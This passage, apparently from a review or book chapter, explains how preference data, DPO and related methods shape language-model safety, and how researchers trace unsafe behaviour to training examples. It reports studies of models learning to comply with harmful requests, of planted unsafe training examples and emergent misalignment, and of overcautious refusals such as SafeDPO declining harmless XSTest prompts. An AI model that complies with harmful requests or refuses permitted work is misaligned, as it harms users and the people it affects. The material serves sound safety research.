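All these audits looked for faults that the researchers already had in mind. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, built a method that finds the differences between answers by itself and then checks which of them people prefer. It works as follows:

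1. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one answer's list from the other's leaves a description of how the two differ.
2. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network, learns to rebuild that difference from only 32 numbers, called features, of which about four are non-zero for any one pair. This limit pushes each feature to stand for one recognisable contrast. A positive value means that answer A has more of the quality, and a negative value means that B does.
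3. A language model reads five pairs with large values for a feature and describes the contrast, for example "refuses user's request". Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the results don't match its values.
4. A logistic regression estimates how each feature affects the vote.

The regression has the form

P(A wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

where z is the value of the feature and ℓ is the difference in length between the answers. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Including ℓ matters because people often prefer longer answers, and a refusal is usually short. The researchers then convert β into a change in the win rate.

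They applied this to seven datasets, after removing questions with one correct answer, such as mathematics. Four of the datasets are relevant here:

| Dataset | Quality of the answer | Change in win rate | Share of pairs where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points | 9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 points | 27% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
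| Tülu 3 | Fulfils a request that breaks content rules | +10 points | 15% |

Refusing was the most unpopular quality on LMArena. Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the largest values for this quality and found mostly justified refusals, often paired with an unsafe answer. LMArena voters also disliked answers that avoided sexual content (−14 points), and this held after the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal.

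The Tülu 3 result is smaller but perhaps more surprising, because it didn't rely on crowd voting. The judge model strongly favoured fluent, complete answers and marked down short ones, which may have lowered the scores of refusals. The regression controls for word count, but not for everything else that makes a refusal look incomplete.

These are correlations, and the method explains some datasets better than others. A reward model trained on the full text gives a rough upper limit on how well anyone can predict the votes. The 32 features achieved 93% of that model's improvement over guessing on LMArena but only 30% on HH, so the list of features for HH is missing most of what drove the choices.

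### Swapping a thousand labels

Each feature has a value for each pair, so the method can also be used to find the pairs responsible. Movva and colleagues took the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and swapped the labels so that the refusal won. This was a small change, since the two LMArena releases they used have about 240,000 votes before filtering.

They trained two reward models with 3 billion parameters each, one on the original votes and one on the votes after the swap. They tested both on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where the model must pick the best answer and guessing would score 25%. The model trained on the original votes scored 8.9%, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. The model trained on the votes after the swap scored 46.2%. Scores for other skills, such as mathematics and following instructions, did not differ significantly between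 the two models.

The researchers report this as a "+37%" safety gain, meaning 37 percentage points. That is a large improvement for so few labels, but the better reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. The researchers didn't use it to train a chatbot, so the result shows that mislabelled pairs can distort a reward model, but not how much safer a chatbot would become.

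LMArena also uses its votes to rank chatbots, so the same preference affects which models rank highest. When the researchers recalculated the ratings with the 1,000 swapped labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A developer who wants to rank high under the original votes has a reason to train a model that refuses less.

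### Labels that no audit can correct

Swapping labels assumes that the voters were wrong. The clearest refusals that Movva and colleagues print are all responses to requests for fiction, most of it sexual or grotesque. Few people would defend the story about a woman and her dog. But another request is for a comic interview with a plane crash survivor who has evidently eaten the other passengers. Many adults would think it prudish to refuse that one, and swapping the labels on such pairs replaces the voters' taste with the researchers'.

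In HH, many labels may record no real preference. GPT-4 Turbo gave both answers the same ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness in 73% of the pairs. Revel and colleagues also examined a public reward model trained partly on HH, and found that it disagreed with the human label on 26% of the pairs. An earlier version that had not been trained on HH made the same choice as the later one on most of these pairs. When GPT-4 Turbo, which was trained separately, rated one answer above the other in these pairs, it agreed with the human label only 34% of the time and with the reward model the rest of the time. Some of these labels are probably mistakes. Others may reflect a judgement that people make and language models don't, and comparing models can't show which are which.

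Measuring disagreement between annotators properly requires several judgements from each person. The Community Alignment dataset identifies its annotators, so Movva and colleagues could estimate a separate β for each of them. Annotators disagreed most, by far, over whether an answer should use paragraphs or bullet points. Those with different political views also differed over answers that stressed sustainability. A developer could let each user choose a format, but usually needs one rule for everyone about which requests a model should refuse. Simply combining HH with LMArena votes doesn't provide that rule, because HH annotators favoured refusing harmful requests and LMArena voters favoured answering them.

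## How training on preference pairs treats a harmful answer

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes a harmful chosen answer more likely, however bad the rejected one was. Training on preference pairs uses only the comparison between the two answers, so a harmful chosen answer can still make the model safer if the rejected one is worse. Wrong labels do the most damage when they cluster on one kind of request, because the model can then learn to comply with those requests even if 95% of the labels in the whole dataset are right.

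### The three losses

Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the *loss*. The formulas below give the loss for a single record, which consists of a prompt x, a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. The full loss is the average of these losses over the dataset.

For SFT on the chosen answers, the formula is

SFT loss = −log π(y⁺ | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. The loss is zero if the model is certain to give the chosen answer, and it grows as that probability falls. The rejected answer does not appear in the formula.

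A reward model learns its scores, r(x, y), from the *Bradley–Terry* loss, named after two statisticians who published a model of paired comparisons in 1952:

Bradley–Terry loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between the scores into the probability that a person prefers the chosen answer. The loss depends only on this difference, so scores of 5 and 3 give the same loss (0.13) as scores of −5 and −7.

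Reinforcement learning then trains the model to give answers that score well without drifting too far from a *reference model*, π₀, usually the model after SFT. It maximises the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models' answers differ. A smaller β allows more drift.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. For any scoring function r, the model that maximises this objective is

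π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this expresses the score in terms of the model's own probabilities. When Rafailov and colleagues put that expression into the Bradley–Terry loss, Z(x) cancels because it is the same for both answers:

DPO loss = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)])

Each fraction is an answer's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model. The loss falls when the chosen answer's fraction rises relative to the rejected answer's.

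In the HH conversation about framing a homeless man, both replies help the detective, and the chosen one is only less bad. SFT on the chosen reply trains the model to imitate it. DPO makes the chosen reply more likely relative to the worse one, which is reasonable, but nothing in the loss trains the model to decline. A reward model could fit this pair perfectly while giving both replies high scores.

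Training with DPO usually still involves imitation, because SFT normally comes first. When no suitable SFT model exists, Rafailov and colleagues recommend training a reference model on the chosen answers. DPO then starts from a model that has already been trained to imitate any harmful content in those answers.

### One request and two answers

Suppose an employee asks for a fake doctor's note and the model can only refuse or comply. Many people label this pair, and a share p of them prefer the refusal. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals p, which requires

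exp(r(refuse) − r(comply)) = p/(1 − p)

Substituting this into the formula for π* gives the odds of refusal after training:

π*(refuse)/π*(comply) = π₀(refuse)/π₀(comply) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

*BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version with an extra factor for safety. A common choice for β is 0.1, which raises p/(1 − p) to the tenth power. The last column below assumes that the reference model refuses half the time.

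| Labels favouring refusal | Odds of refusal multiplied by | Refusals after training |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6.1 trillion | Practically 100% |
| 70% | 4,784 | 99.98% |
| 55% | 7.4 | 88% |
| 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 30% | 1/4,784 | 0.02% |

Lowering the share of correct labels from 95% to 70% reduces the multiplier by a factor of more than a billion, but the model still almost always refuses. At 30%, training favors the harmful answer, and even a model that refused 99% of the time beforehand would refuse only 2% of the time afterward.

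The majority label wins because of how DPO weights its examples. According to Rafailov and colleagues, each pair's influence on the next update is proportional to the probability that the current model assigns to the opposite label. With 95% correct labels, training settles where a correct pair has a weight of 0.05 and a wrong one has a weight of 0.95. Each wrong pair then has 19 times the influence of a correct one, but there are 19 times as many correct pairs, so the total influence of each group is equal. As the share of wrong labels grows, this balance shifts towards compliance.

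The distribution of the errors can therefore matter more than their number. For example, a dataset might have 700 harmful requests with 20 labels each, with 700 of the 14,000 labels wrong. If every request has one wrong label, p is 0.95 for each and the model learns to refuse them all. If the errors instead all fall on 50 requests for fake medical documents, with 14 wrong labels each, p is 0.30 for those requests. The model then learns to comply with those 50 and refuse the other 650. An audit that reported only the overall error rate would give 5% in both cases.

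Labeling errors can reverse a preference for one group of requests if they are concentrated in that group, whereas errors scattered across the data only weaken it. This fits the LMArena experiment, where swapping a small number of labels, all on refusals, made a reward model much safer.

### Where real training departs from the example

The example assumes that many people label each pair, but most datasets have one label per pair. Then p is either 1 or 0, and the formula multiplies the odds by infinity or zero. As *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024) explains, DPO then tends to ignore the penalty for drifting from the reference model and to overfit the labels. In practice, a model generalises between similar requests, so p behaves roughly like the share of correct labels among similar prompts. A large model that trains for long enough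 may still memorise individual labelling mistakes.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), an alternative to DPO, aims for a fixed gap between the two answers instead of widening it without limit. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes an artificial experiment in which DPO tended to overfit and IPO could avoid doing so. In the two-answer example with the same β, IPO's loss is lowest when the odds of refusal have been multiplied by exp(5(2p − 1)). This factor is 148 for unanimous labels, 7.4 for p = 0.70 and 1/7.4 for p = 0.30. IPO would therefore limit the damage from concentrated errors, but it would still reverse the preference.

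The formula also describes a model that has finished learning. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, point out that developers rarely train until the loss stops improving, partly because doing so can make training unstable. They also found that changing β did not predictably control how far DPO moved a Llama 3.1 model from its reference, and that its answer quality collapsed when β was 0.01. The multipliers in the table are useful for comparing cases, but not for predicting how often a real model will refuse.

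Another assumption is that all annotators share a single score for each answer, apart from random error. That is doubtful for a mixture of HH and LMArena labels, since the two groups of annotators disagreed about refusals.

The most serious departure is that a real model can give more than two answers. DPO's loss can fall while the chosen answer becomes *less* likely, as long as the rejected answer loses even more probability. The lost probability goes to other answers. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They demonstrated it by training small models on one prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

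Razin and colleagues explain this by how the model represents words. Each word has a vector, and training on the pair moves the model along the difference between the two vectors. "No" and "Never" have similar meanings, so the shared part of their vectors largely cancels out. The remaining difference can point towards an unrelated word or even one with the opposite meaning.

The same thing can happen with whole answers. Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a safety test *fell* from 74.4% to 33.4%. To find the pairs responsible, they add up the model's internal vectors over the chosen answer to get a, do the same for the rejected answer to get b, and calculate

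similarity score = a · b − a · a

Pairs with high scores contributed most to the displacement. Removing them prevented the drop in safety and worked better than adding an SFT term to the training loss. This problem can occur even when every label is correct, so a developer who only checked whether the better answer was labeled as preferred would miss it.

Other papers describe related imbalances. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues) argues that the rejected answer has too much influence on the loss, which makes it hard to raise the probability of the chosen one. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models understand one answer in a pair better than the other and that this weakens their safety.

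### A test on four older models

The HH experiments by Li and colleagues offer a rough test of the predictions drawn from the losses. The researchers used four models from 2023, Llama-7B and three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, so the results are mainly of historical interest. They ran SFT on the chosen answers, then trained two versions of each resulting model, one with DPO and one with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a separate reward model.

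As expected, toxicity rose slightly after SFT and fell after both PPO and DPO. The same pattern appeared with toxic and non-toxic sentence openings, and with instructions that encouraged or discouraged abuse. But the net changes were often within the margin of error.

The data may explain why the effect was so small. Only 5.7% of the chosen answers and 8.6% of the rejected ones scored above 0.5 for toxicity, so at most 14.3% of the pairs contain a highly toxic answer. Training on the rest can teach a model little about severe toxicity. When exactly one answer in a pair is highly toxic, it is the rejected one at least 60% of the time. In the two-answer example, the optimum with 60% correct labels would multiply the odds of the better answer by about 58. The actual models changed far less, so training clearly stopped well short of that optimum. The test also required the models to continue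 sentences from web pages, which are quite different from HH conversations.

The effect on stereotypes was much larger. Li and colleagues asked the models whether they agreed with 1,152 stereotyped statements about 24 groups. The rate of agreement rose from less than 0.4 to more than 0.8 over the whole process, mostly during SFT. The models probably learned to agree from HH, where many chosen answers go along with what the user has said, but the researchers didn't test that explanation. If it is right, a filter for toxic answers would not have prevented the increase, because a model can learn to agree from answers that contain no stereotypes.

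SFT was also the main cause of a 25% fall in accuracy on a test of common misconceptions. But training on pairs made the models do worse on a privacy test, in which a user told the model someone's personal details, said they were private and then asked for them. The models revealed the details 12% more often after the full process, mostly because of PPO and DPO. Li and colleagues, who also estimated the influence of individual examples, suggest that comparisons of helpfulness taught the models to comply with the latest request.

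The models got better at recognising immoral acts at both stages, and the share they missed fell from 56.8% to 38.3% after PPO and to 40.3% after DPO. Their writing also became more predictable during SFT, and usually even more predictable afterwards. Li and colleagues think this could make bad behaviour more consistent.

### Swapping and discarding unsafe pairs

In many pairs, the more helpful answer is also the harmful one. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, deal with this by using PKU-SafeRLHF's separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They begin with the more helpful answer as the chosen one and apply a simple rule before training:

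- If the chosen answer is safe, keep the pair as it is.
- If the chosen answer is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, swap them.
- If both answers are unsafe, discard the pair.

The rule follows from giving every unsafe answer a score of minus infinity. Any safe answer then ranks above any unsafe one, however helpful the unsafe one is. Ranking two unsafe answers is pointless because the ideal model would give neither. This assumes that the reference model can give at least one safe answer to every prompt, such as a refusal.

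SafeDPO also adds a margin, Δ, to pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. If h is the difference inside σ in the DPO loss, the loss for these pairs becomes −log σ(h − Δ). Training must then raise the probability of the safe answer further relative to the unsafe one to reach the same loss, so these pairs keep their influence for longer. A very large margin made the answers less helpful.

Kim and colleagues compared several ways of preparing about 27,000 training pairs for a 7-billion-parameter model. An automatic classifier judged the answers to the dataset's own test prompts, and GPT-5.1 judged the answers to XSTest.

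| Training | Safe answers, dataset's test prompts | Safe answers, unsafe XSTest prompts | Refusals, safe XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 45.3% | Not reported | Not reported |
| DPO, more helpful answer chosen | 36.0% | 14.5% | 0% |
| Same, but without pairs whose chosen answer is unsafe | 48.9% | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| DPO, less harmful answer chosen | 73.0% | 81.5% | 4.0% |
| SafeDPO | 96.0% | 100% | 12.4% |

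Deleting the bad pairs left the model only slightly safer than it was after SFT. The two-answer example suggests why. If the more helpful answer to some kind of request is usually unsafe, deletion leaves few labels for those requests, so DPO gets little training signal to change how the model answers them. Swapping the answers provides labels that favour the safe answer.

Choosing the less harmful answer worked much better, even though some of the chosen answers were still unsafe. Kim and colleagues credit SafeDPO's remaining lead mainly to swapping and discarding, since SafeDPO's share of safe answers was already high without the margin. Adding the same margin to the method that chooses the less harmful answer raised its share of safe answers from 76.8% to 93.9%, as measured by a newer classifier, still below SafeDPO's 97.2%. An automatic scorer also rated SafeDPO's answers as more helpful.

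SafeDPO's extra safety makes it less helpful. When five people rated answers to 100 of the dataset's test questions, they judged 94% of SafeDPO's answers safe and 50% helpful, compared with 43% safe and 87% helpful for the SFT model. Some of the lost helpfulness is intentional, since many of these questions ask for something harmful. But SafeDPO also refused 12.4% of the harmless XSTest prompts, many of which resemble harmful ones, such as a question about killing someone in a video game.

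Cherednichenko and Klypa found a similar trade-off in models from eight families. Models trained with DPO or SafeDPO resisted harmful requests well, but they refused harmless requests more often and gave worse answers. In a Gemma 2 model, both methods also made the chosen answers markedly less likely, so correcting the labels doesn't prevent likelihood displacement.

The rule also depends on the safety labels, so if an annotator wrongly marks a harmless chosen answer as unsafe, the rule may turn a good pair into a bad one by swapping the answers. With a judge as strict as the one Kumar and colleagues used, the rule would discard most PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, and some kinds of harmful request could lose all their examples unless the developer wrote safe answers for them.

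### Pairs from several models

The theory behind DPO assumes that both answers in a pair come from the reference model. Developers often use answers from a stronger model instead, expecting them to be better examples. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, found that this can produce a much less safe model than training on the model's own answers.

Six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters received the same kind of SFT, and each was then trained with DPO on 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. Only the source of the answers varied. GPT-4o rated the trained models' responses to 100 harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5, and an attack counted as successful only if the response scored 5. The table gives the average over the six models.

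| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Average attack success rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred answer from the dataset | The model's own | 57% | 31–69% |
| A larger model's | The model's own | 55% | 33–69% |
| GPT-4o's | The model's own | 54% | 30–66% |
| Best from six models | Worst from the same six | 28% | 3–45% |
| Original human-labelled pairs | Original human-labelled pairs | 26% | 4–41% |
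| Best from eleven models | Worst from the same eleven | 22% | 4–39% |
| The model's own best | The model's own worst | 14% | 1–29% |

The source of the answers barely affected general ability. In a parallel experiment with general-purpose prompts, average scores on five standard tests usually varied by no more than a percentage point or two, so a developer who looked only at those tests would see no problem.

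Wang and colleagues think the models learned superficial differences between the two sources. When GPT-4o's answers were the chosen ones, a simple classifier could separate chosen from rejected answers almost perfectly, and the DPO loss fell nearly to zero within the first few steps. The loss responds to any difference between the answers, including style. Once a model can tell the two sources apart, every pair has a low weight and the model learns little more, even if it hasn't learned when to refuse.

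The researchers tried to identify the superficial difference. On Llama-2-7B, pairing the human-preferred answers with the model's own gave an attack success rate of 51%. The rate was 49% after they matched the answers' average lengths, 60% after they removed formatting marks, and 53% after they kept only pairs whose answers were equally relevant to the prompt. None of these differences seems to be the main cause. Their explanation is plausible, but they haven't shown which cues the models used.

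The safest models were trained on pairs that the classifier could separate moderately well. If the two answers are almost indistinguishable, the difference in safety may be too small or inconsistent for a model to learn from.

The comparison also changes both where the answers came from and how the better one was chosen. In the bottom row and both rows with a pool of models, a reward model picked the best and worst answers. In the top three rows, the researchers assumed that the outside answer was better. If both answers were refusals, such a pair could teach only style. Among the methods that used the reward model, the gap is much smaller, at 14% for a model's own answers against 22% and 28% for the pools. On a cruder measure, which checks for stock refusal phrases, the pool of eleven models even does better, with an average of 36% against 54%. Wang and colleagues don't report attack success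 rates before DPO, so we can't tell from their results whether pairs with GPT-4o's answers made the models less safe or just failed to make them safer.

At least one experiment had a better result when the chosen and rejected answers came from different models. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) trained a small add-on for a model, using a safer model's answers as chosen and the original model's as rejected. DPO alone improved safety but damaged the quality of the text, while SFT alone gave fluent text but only a small gain in safety. SFT on the safer model's answers followed by DPO gave both safety and fluency. The SFT may help by teaching the original model the safer model's style before DPO begins.

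Answers from a stronger model are therefore not always harmful, but they aren't reliably safe. Developers who use this shortcut, as the Olmo team does for many of its pairs, would be sensible to check that the chosen answers to safety prompts are safer than the rejected ones.

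## Tracing unsafe behaviour to particular training examples

Data attribution means estimating which training examples caused a given behaviour. In its clearest success so far, researchers traced a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2 to certain DPO preference pairs, and retraining without those pairs removed most of it. Tracing toxic output to pretraining documents has worked much less well. Attribution scores for either kind of data are predictions that researchers have to test by retraining the model.

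### Influence functions

The most direct way to measure an example's effect is to train the model again without it. For the 378,000 pairs in OLMo 2's preference data, that would take 378,000 training runs. An *influence function* estimates the result from a single trained model:

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example, z′ is the answer to explain and L is the loss. The gradient ∇L lists how much the loss would change with a small change in each of the model's parameters. If the gradients for z and z′ point in similar directions, learning z usually makes z′ more likely. Dividing I by the number of training examples gives an estimate of how much the loss on z′ would rise if the developer removed z. When z′ is an unsafe answer, removing an example with a high I should therefore make it less likely.

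H is the *Hessian*, which describes how sharply the training loss curves. In a model with one parameter, gradients of 2 and 3 give an influence of 6 if the curvature is 1, but only 1.5 if it is 4, because the parameter moves less when the loss curves steeply. The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with 7 billion parameters it has 49 quintillion entries. A matrix that size is far too large to store, let alone invert.

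The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers rarely train a neural network that far, and that its loss often has flat or downward-curving directions. The usual corrections change what the formula estimates, so it no longer matches the effect of removing one example. Even the true effect of removing one example can be misleading, because if a hundred examples teach the same unsafe behaviour, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, even though removing all of them would change the model's behaviour.

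Researchers use several approximations to avoid the full Hessian:

- *Gradient similarity* ignores curvature and simply compares the two gradients.
- *EK-FAC* treats the layers of the network as independent of each other. Within a layer, it also treats the incoming activity as independent of the gradients.
- *DataInf* also handles each layer separately. It inverts a simple matrix for each training example and averages the inverses, when it should average first and then invert.

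DataInf speeds up the calculation by averaging inverses instead of inverting the average, which changes the answer. For the numbers 1 and 3, the average of the inverses is 2/3, while the inverse of the average is 1/2. The upper limit on the error grows with the square of the number of parameters in the largest layer, so DataInf is best suited to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only small add-on matrices.

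### Influence scores for the HH data

Li and colleagues used DataInf to look for the HH examples responsible for the changes they had measured in toxicity, stereotypes, ethics, truthfulness and privacy. For each training stage, they used that stage's loss and compared the model's outputs before and after the stage. For PPO, the scores apply to the reward model rather than the assistant.

Li and colleagues summarised each stage with a contribution score between −1 and 1. They divided every example's influence by the largest influence in the dataset, averaged the results and reversed the sign. A positive score means the average example pushed the model towards the change they had measured. For SFT and truthfulness in the largest Pythia model, the score was only 0.021, because a few examples had very large effects and most had almost none. When they picked out HH examples that looked harmful,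 the individual scores mostly matched their expectations.

These scores are only estimates. Li and colleagues had trained all the parameters of their models, so they had to compress the changes into a LoRA-like form, which loses information. The scores also describe a small change to the finished model, so applying them to all of training assumes that the same examples mattered throughout. Li and colleagues defend the method by noting that the loss functions are convex, or bowl-shaped. The loss is convex in the model's outputs, but the formula requires it to be convex in the parameters, which it generally isn't.

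The scores also can't show whether SFT or DPO contributed more to the unsafe behaviour, because each score is relative to the most influential example in its own stage. Most importantly, Li and colleagues didn't retrain any model without the examples they identified.

### A harmful habit in OLMo 2

Researchers usually test attribution methods by planting harmful examples in the training data and checking whether the method finds them. They do this because nobody knows which examples in a real corpus cause unsafe behaviour, as *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) explains. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri of Goodfire instead studied a fault that nobody had planted in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which after DPO answers many harmful requests that come with an instruction about length or format.

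For example, when given the request for false information about a competitor, the SFT model refused in all 100 attempts, while the DPO model complied in 95. Without the 50-word limit, both models always refused. Xiao and Aranguri found the same pattern across 120 prompts from a log of real conversations, and a stronger one in the 32-billion-parameter model.

They traced the habit as follows:

1. Grok 4 wrote 8,000 harmful requests, and the researchers added formatting instructions. They kept 150 requests that the SFT model always refused and that the DPO model answered only with the instruction.
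2. They ran both models' answers through the SFT model and averaged its internal activity over each answer. Subtracting the SFT answer's average from the DPO answer's gave a *behaviour difference vector*. They averaged the 150 vectors into one, called the *probe*.
3. For every DPO training pair, they did the same with the chosen and rejected answers, which gave a *datapoint difference vector*.
4. They ranked the pairs by how closely their vectors matched the direction of the probe.

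In symbols, with a(y) for the average activity on answer y:

b = a(DPO answer) − a(SFT answer)

d = a(chosen answer) − a(rejected answer)

score = (b · d) / (|b| |d|)

where b stands for the averaged probe in the last line. A score of 1 means that the pair pushes the model in exactly the direction of the bad habit, and −1 means that it pushes the opposite way. As a check, the researchers added the probe to the SFT model's activity while it was writing. The model then complied with harmful requests, but almost only when they included a formatting instruction.

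The highest-ranked pairs combined a harmful or crude request with detailed instructions, and the chosen answer complied while the rejected one refused. Four of the top five asked for crude or sexual comedy, and the other asked for a poem mocking a public figure's looks. None involved business rivals or false information, so a search for training examples that resembled the competitor prompt would probably have missed them.

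Xiao and Aranguri then changed the data and repeated DPO from the SFT model:

| Change to the DPO data | Fall in harmful answers | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% | Slightly more needless refusals |
| Swap the labels on those pairs | 78% | Slightly worse at mathematics, slightly more needless refusals |
| Remove all pairs with an answer from four of the 20 source models | 84% | No significant change in mathematics |

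Swapping labels worked better than deletion, as expected if the labels were wrong, and Movva and colleagues had similar success swapping labels in the LMArena data. But some of these labels are debatable. The lowest-ranked pairs favour refusal, and one of them rewards the model for declining to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme.

The 84% result is less precise than it looks. If the 20 models supplied equal shares of the answers, removing every pair that involved any of the four models would delete about 37% of the data, compared with 8% for removing the 30,000 pairs. Different ranking methods also picked different sets of four. The best set came from a version of the probe that scored each pair by its closest match to any of the 150 vectors.

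The researchers compared the probe with two other ways to rank the pairs. In one, GPT-5-mini scored how much more toxic the chosen answer was than the rejected one. The other was LESS, a method based on gradient similarity. The probe did best when they removed 30,000 pairs, but both alternatives did better than the probe when they removed the fewest pairs.

Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with LESS and $500 with GPT-5-mini. The $30 excludes the cost of building the probe. To find the 150 requests, the researchers generated 100 answers to each of 8,000 prompts from both models, with and without the formatting instruction. GPT-5-mini had to score all 3.2 million answers, about four times as many as in the $500 ranking. The probe is cheap for a developer who already has a good set of examples of the behaviour, but finding those examples can be expensive.

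### Tracing a concept instead of an answer

A standard influence function explains the whole of one answer, including the parts that have nothing to do with safety. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that recommends violent revenge and also mentions identity checks and free-speech law. The standard method linked this answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food.

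Their alternative measures influence on a concept such as "evil", which they represent as a direction v in the model's internal activity. They replace the loss on the answer with v · a(x), the strength of the concept when the model reads text x, and keep the rest of the formula the same. For the revenge example, this method found training data about crime, conspiracy theories and slavery.

Computing gradients is slow, so they also tested a much simpler *vector filter*, which scores a training example by v · a(z). On 1,000 examples it took 57 seconds, while both influence methods took nearly 20 minutes, not counting the work on the Hessian.

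Kowal and colleagues then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model on English conversations from OASST1, a volunteer-written collection that is about 2% to 3% toxic. A language model rated how "evil" the answers were from 0 to 100, and another test measured how well the fine-tuned model followed instructions in long conversations.

| Training data | "Evil" score | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
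| None (base model) | 0.5 | 38 |
| All the conversations | 2.3 | 67 |
| The 5% that the vector filter rated safest | 0.8 | 67 |

The simplest method gave the best result, and the model learned as much from a twentieth of the data. But even the highest of these "evil" scores is very low. The scores also generally rose with the amount of training data, so part of the improvement may come from training on less data.

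The vector filter isn't always reliable. In other experiments, Kowal and colleagues mixed good examples with bad ones and tried to find the bad ones that made a model behave badly in general. The filter did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as bad medical advice did, but it sometimes failed completely when the bad examples were mistakes in school mathematics. The slower influence methods were more dependable in that case.

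### Finding unsafe examples and making a model safer

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods. For one part of it, they mixed between 66 and 97 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless conversations, less than 1% of the data. To check that so few examples affect a model's behaviour, they fine-tuned three models with and without the unsafe examples. The table shows the attack success rate for each of the three collections that supplied those examples.

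| Model | ToxicChat, with | ToxicChat, without | XSTest-response, with | XSTest-response, without | JailbreakBench, with | JailbreakBench, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 9% | 5% | 74% | 62% | 39% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 17% | 11% | 68% | 52% | 53% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 41% | 32% | 86% | 62% | 60% | 56% |

The unsafe examples raised the rate in all nine comparisons, by 4 to 24 percentage points, but most of the unsafe answers appeared even without them. Pythia had no assistant training before this experiment, so its unsafe answers in the "without" columns must come from pretraining, from harmless conversations that taught it to do as users ask, or from both. The comparison doesn't include the models before fine-tuning, so it can't separate these causes.

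Jiao and colleagues scored each method by how high it ranked the unsafe examples, where 1 is perfect and a random order would score below 0.01. WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise harmful requests and answers, scored 0.83 on average. LESS, an attribution method, scored between 0.63 and 0.70, depending on the model. When the researchers added about a hundred refusals of harmful requests to the data, WildGuard still scored 0.82, but LESS fell to between 0.37 and 0.52. Attribution methods often flagged the refusals as unsafe because they contained requests similar to those in the unsafe examples. Deleting the flagged examples would therefore also remove some of the safety training data.

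The results also depended on which answers the methods were used to trace. The main tests used answers from the unsafe collections, but a developer investigating an incident would have the model's own unsafe answer. When Jiao and colleagues used Pythia's own unsafe answers, LESS's score on XSTest-response fell from 0.72 to 0.006, no better than a random order.

On XSTest-response, WildGuard was much better than LESS at finding the unsafe examples. But when Jiao and colleagues retrained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model without the 30 examples that each method ranked highest, its attack success rate was still 86% after removing WildGuard's choices and 72% after removing those from LESS. A classifier identifies examples whose text is harmful, and these may not be the ones that change the model most.

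That gap is less certain than it looks because the tests seem to be very small. Every XSTest-response rate is a multiple of 2%, which is what ten prompts with five answers each would give. LESS was also used to explain ten examples. If these were the same ten, LESS had an advantage over WildGuard, which was used without any information about the test.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, ran a larger retraining test on emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow training on narrow bad examples. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 SFT model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. They then tried different ways of removing a fifth of the examples, retraining 12 times for each.

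| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| A random 20% | About 45% |
| The 20% with the most influence | About 40% |
| The 20% with the least influence | Almost 55% |
| The 20% that WildGuard rated most harmful | About 45% |
| The 20% that WildGuard rated least harmful | About 47% |

Influence scores clearly contained information that WildGuard's ratings lacked. But removing the worst-scoring fifth of the examples left most of the misalignment in place, because the remaining bad advice had the same effect on the model. Training on a random 5% of the examples made the model about as misaligned as training on the full dataset. The scores also worked best on the model used to compute them, so a list of dangerous examples for one model may not work as well for another.

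### Describing what preference data teaches

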